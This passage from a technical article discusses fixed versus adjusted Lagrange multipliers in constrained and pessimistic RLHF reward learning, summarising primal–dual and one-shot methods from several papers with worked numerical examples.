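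Minibatches add noise, because estimating a summed loss from a batch means multiplying the batch average by N. The earlier formula, √(2ζN/m), gives an error of about 8 for a batch of 64 from 1,000 comparisons when the radius is 2.

A small α averages out this noise but makes λ adjust more slowly. At s = 1 and N = 1,000, keeping the noise in each update below 10% of λ requires α of about 0.0002. If the policy then moves to s = 3, λ takes about 65 updates to come within 10% of its new matching value. A full pass over the comparisons removes the sampling error and takes little compute for 1,000 comparisons. For a large dataset, the designer can train the reward on batches and do a full pass only before changing λ.

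### Oscillation and averaging

If the optimizer solves the reward problem exactly each time, the policy and λ ascend the same concave objective in a convex class, so sufficiently small steps should not cycle. In practice, the optimizer usually takes only a few gradient steps on the reward between policy updates. It then runs gradient descent on the reward alongside gradient ascent on the policy and λ, and each update uses slightly outdated values of the others.

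*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) explains the resulting rotation with a simple game. The objective is proportional to the product of two variables, and one variable moves to increase it while the other moves to decrease it. When both take plain gradient steps at the same time, they circle the solution and their distance from it grows by a factor of √(1 + α²σ²) per step, where α is the step size and σ is the strength of the interaction. With ασ = 0.1, the distance grows by only 0.5% per step, but by about 145-fold over 1,000 steps.

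Relative value is linear in the policy's probabilities and linear in the reward, so the policy and the reward can rotate around each other even when λ is fixed. The log-likelihood adds curvature that damps this rotation, except along pairs that nobody compared. Fixing the coefficient therefore removes only one source of oscillation.

Even when the iterates circle, their average can converge. To use that average, a designer would have to either average the policies' output probabilities, rather than their weights, or draw one of the saved policies at random.

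The updates can also cycle because the reward class is not convex. In the class of three rewards, the selected reward keeps alternating between the best fit and the harsh reward. The average excess loss is 3, so if a training log shows only this average, the run will appear to have reached the intended radius.

### Evidence from constraints on the policy

Most experiments with adjusted multipliers in language-model training constrain the policy's expected reward, its cost (a learned score for harmfulness) or its KL divergence from a reference model, rather than the likelihood of a reward. Their results are indirect evidence here because they show how feedback on a multiplier behaves in training, but not what happens when the multiplier controls a confidence set.

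An early example is *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024), in which Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. They used two rewards, one for word overlap with a reference reply and one for matching its intent. Each reward was useful only up to a point, after which a separate evaluation score fell, so they set a threshold for each reward near that point and used multipliers to enforce the thresholds. For comparison, they trained PPO with fixed weights on the two rewards. They took these weights from the best of 10 initial runs, and used the same number of runs to find the thresholds.

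In experiments by Moskovitz and colleagues, two of the constrained methods scored better in evaluation than fixed weights over 128,000 training steps and five random seeds. Both kept the policy close to the original model while requiring the rewards to reach their thresholds. In runs three times as long, with three seeds, the constrained method they tested was also more stable than PPO. A third constrained method, which maximized the rewards subject to upper limits, did less well, and they attribute this to unstable optimization.

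Setting the thresholds 10% too high or too low reduced performance. A multiplier can only enforce the limit it is given, and likelihood radii are uncertain by much more than 10%. For a ten-parameter linear reward, the two rules discussed earlier gave radii of about 9 and 89.

Moskovitz and colleagues also bounded the multipliers and used little momentum, because otherwise the multipliers stayed high for too long after the policy had satisfied a constraint. They found that the learned value estimates were too inaccurate early in training to measure violations, so they used the rewards collected in each episode instead. A likelihood constraint avoids this estimation problem because the designer can compute the excess loss from recorded data.

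They also argue for adjusting the multipliers even when the best values are known, since training with those values fixed may not reach a saddle point. For example, suppose a policy earns 1 for one response and 0 for another but may give the first response at most 30% of the time. With a multiplier of 1 and no KL term, every policy has the same penalized score, including the one that always gives the first response, which breaks the limit. The concern is weaker in pessimistic reward learning with a convex reward class, where any policy that ties for the best score at λ* also solves the constrained problem, as shown earlier. The optimizer can still fail to reach a saddle point.

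In the same experiments, ordinary PPO already adjusted its KL coefficient by feedback, raising it when the divergence exceeded a threshold and lowering it otherwise. The gains over PPO therefore do not come from replacing a fixed KL coefficient with an adjusted one. KL is easier to control than a likelihood radius, because it can be estimated from the policy's own samples and its threshold does not depend on the number of comparisons.

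### RAMBO: a worst-case model of the environment

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022), a closer precedent from offline reinforcement learning, trains a policy against the worst environment model consistent with recorded data. The model predicts the next state and reward after each action, so it has the same role as the reward function in preference learning.

The paper's theory constrains the model to a set containing every model whose predictions are close enough to those of the maximum-likelihood model, measured by the mean squared total variation distance over the recorded states and actions. The set does not limit the model's predictions where there are no data, as with rewards on uncompared responses.

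The practical algorithm alternates between two updates. The first trains the policy on a mixture of recorded and simulated experience. The second trains the model to predict the recorded transitions accurately while making outcomes that are good for the policy less likely. This keeps the model only approximately within the allowed set, but the published guarantee is for an exact solution of the constrained problem.

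Rigter and colleagues report that RAMBO outperformed the leading methods of the time on D4RL, a standard collection of offline tasks, and that training the model adversarially was crucial to this. The result supports alternating updates with a worst-case model, but it doesn't show whether a coefficient should stay fixed, because the comparison is with models trained in the ordinary way.

### Primal–dual alignment in 2025 and 2026

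Primal–dual methods alternate between updating a policy and updating a multiplier. Recent work has established more about their convergence, again for constraints on the policy.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, maximize helpfulness while limiting expected cost. They first train a model with DPO on helpfulness comparisons. Then, in each round, they train a policy on safety comparisons using the current multiplier on cost, estimate the policy's cost from people's judgements of sampled responses, and adjust the multiplier. After K rounds, the optimization error in both helpfulness and cost is of order 1/√K. Further errors come from the cost estimates and from limited coverage in the preference data. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from the K rounds.

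Du and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with fixed multipliers of 1, 2, 3 and 4. They also continued training the model that had a multiplier of 2, this time with an adjusted multiplier. Less than an hour of extra training clearly improved its helpfulness and safety scores.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adjustment, because the adjusted version also had additional training and used a separate cost model to measure violations, which the fixed versions did not need. All the fixed versions beat the other published methods on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. On a safety test set, an earlier system called Beaver-v3, trained with PPO and an adjusted multiplier, did better than the fixed versions, but it required training three models instead of two.

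Li and colleagues address the gap between an average policy and the final one. Their "optimistic" method uses the latest gradients to predict the next position and then corrects the update. In the language-model experiment, the multiplier's update uses twice the latest gradient minus the previous one. For policies represented by their probabilities, they prove that the final policy and multiplier approach the solution, with the error shrinking by a constant factor each round. For neural networks, they prove convergence only to within some distance of the solution, which depends on approximation and sampling errors. They take the rewards as given, so their theorem does not cover runs in which the reward also changes.

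They illustrate the optimistic method's advantage with a two-response problem, using a KL coefficient of 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6. The plain method oscillates and the optimistic method converges, but the plain method's failure depends on the step size. A calculation near the solution, assuming simultaneous updates with equal steps for the policy and the multiplier, shows that the plain method spirals outward at a step size of 0.6 but inward at any step size below about 0.24.

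The same caution applies to their 7-billion-parameter experiment. The optimistic method scored higher than the plain one on helpfulness and safety, but Li and colleagues deliberately chose aggressive step sizes to make the plain method unstable. The experiment therefore shows that the optimistic method tolerates larger steps, but not that it has an advantage when both methods use well-chosen step sizes.

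With a single constraint, it can be easier to search for the multiplier alone, without also updating a policy. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, estimate one reward from each of two groups' preferences, then maximize the first subject to a minimum for the second. With a KL term in the objective, the best policy for any multiplier has a closed form, so they only have to find the multiplier. After T steps of their gradient method, the final policy violates the constraint by at most the error in the estimated reward plus a term of order 1/T.

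They also give a bisection method, which halves the interval containing the multiplier at each step and needs no step size. The method tightens the constraint to allow for errors in the estimated reward, so with high probability the policy it returns satisfies the true constraint. Bisection requires exact expectations, because if the estimated constraint violation had the wrong sign, the method would discard the half of the interval that contains the multiplier.

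The experiment used about 74,000 training comparisons and limited each prompt to two candidate responses. The estimated violation fell from 0.2394 under the reference policy to 0.0006 on the training data, and to zero on the test data. The guarantees for the final iterate don't cover the heuristic step sizes or the averaged multiplier used in the run. The experiment also measured violations under the learned reward, so the results show that the solver worked but don't establish that the second group's real preferences were met.

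### Finding the coefficient before training

If the multiplier can be found in advance with little compute, the policy needs only one training stage. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed this for safety constraints in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, because they considered primal–dual training computationally demanding and often unstable. They sample responses from the reference model, score them for helpfulness and safety, and use the closed-form policy to calculate the multiplier that meets the constraint. They then train the language model once with that multiplier fixed.

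With 1,000 prompts and 128 responses per prompt, the calculation predicted the trained models' safety improvements well, and the models nearly met their constraints. For moderate safety requirements, the multiplier was stable with about 600 prompts or more. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the multiplier tended to be too large, especially when the safety requirement was strict. Li and colleagues object that a neural network may be unable to reach the closed-form policy the calculation relies on.

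A similar calculation is possible for a likelihood radius, though it has to find the reward as well as the coefficient. If the reward class is convex and the objective includes a KL penalty with weight β, the final reward for a given λ minimizes F(r) + λΛ(r), where F(r) is the maximum over policies of relative value under r minus the KL penalty. By the earlier argument about implied radii, this reward's excess loss never rises as λ rises. Bisection can therefore find the coefficient for the final policy, provided the constraint isn't slack.

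For example, suppose there are again 60 wins out of 100, the reference model gives each response equal probability, the preferred responses are the baseline, and β = 0.1. Coefficients of 0.01 and 0.1 then lead to final radii of 1.33 and 0.23. A radius of 1 requires a coefficient of about 0.024, and the resulting policy gives response a 77% of the time.

With a language model, the designer could freeze the reward model's features, sample responses from the reference model, and solve for the last layer's weights at each trial value of λ. The trained policy would match this calculation only if the features did not change and the sample included the kinds of responses the policy eventually favours. The sample could easily miss rare responses that exploit the reward, so the designer would still have to measure the excess loss after training.

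### The case for a fixed coefficient

A fixed coefficient is much simpler to run. The designer needs only λ, whereas an adjusted coefficient also requires a radius, the log-likelihood of the best fit, an update rule and an update schedule. With a fixed coefficient, training can use ordinary minibatches, and methods such as RPO can combine the reward and the policy in a single training stage. A constant λ also cannot itself cause oscillations.

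The strongest reason to keep λ fixed is that there is no credible ζ for a large network, whose measured best fit depends on its training budget. If ζ is arbitrary, adjusting λ to meet it precisely does not help. A designer who cannot justify a radius may do better to choose λ by testing the results against held-out human judgements, which are a more direct measure.

That choice is valid only for similar runs, so the designer should test λ again after changing the dataset size or the KL coefficient. Recording the excess loss at several checkpoints would reveal the drift and takes little extra work.

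A designer who has a radius in mind can also keep λ fixed within each run and adjust it between runs. In the linear example with a target worth 0.40, the first run uses λ = 0.0158 and ends with an excess loss of 8.9. Multiplying λ by √(8.9/2) gives 0.033 for the second run, which ends with a policy that fully adopts the target and has an excess loss of 4.05. The same rule gives 0.0474 for the third run, which ends at the constrained policy with an excess loss of 2. For the target worth 0.10, the rule roughly halves both λ and the target's share after each run, so the policies at the end of successive runs approach the baseline, which is the constrained policy in that case.
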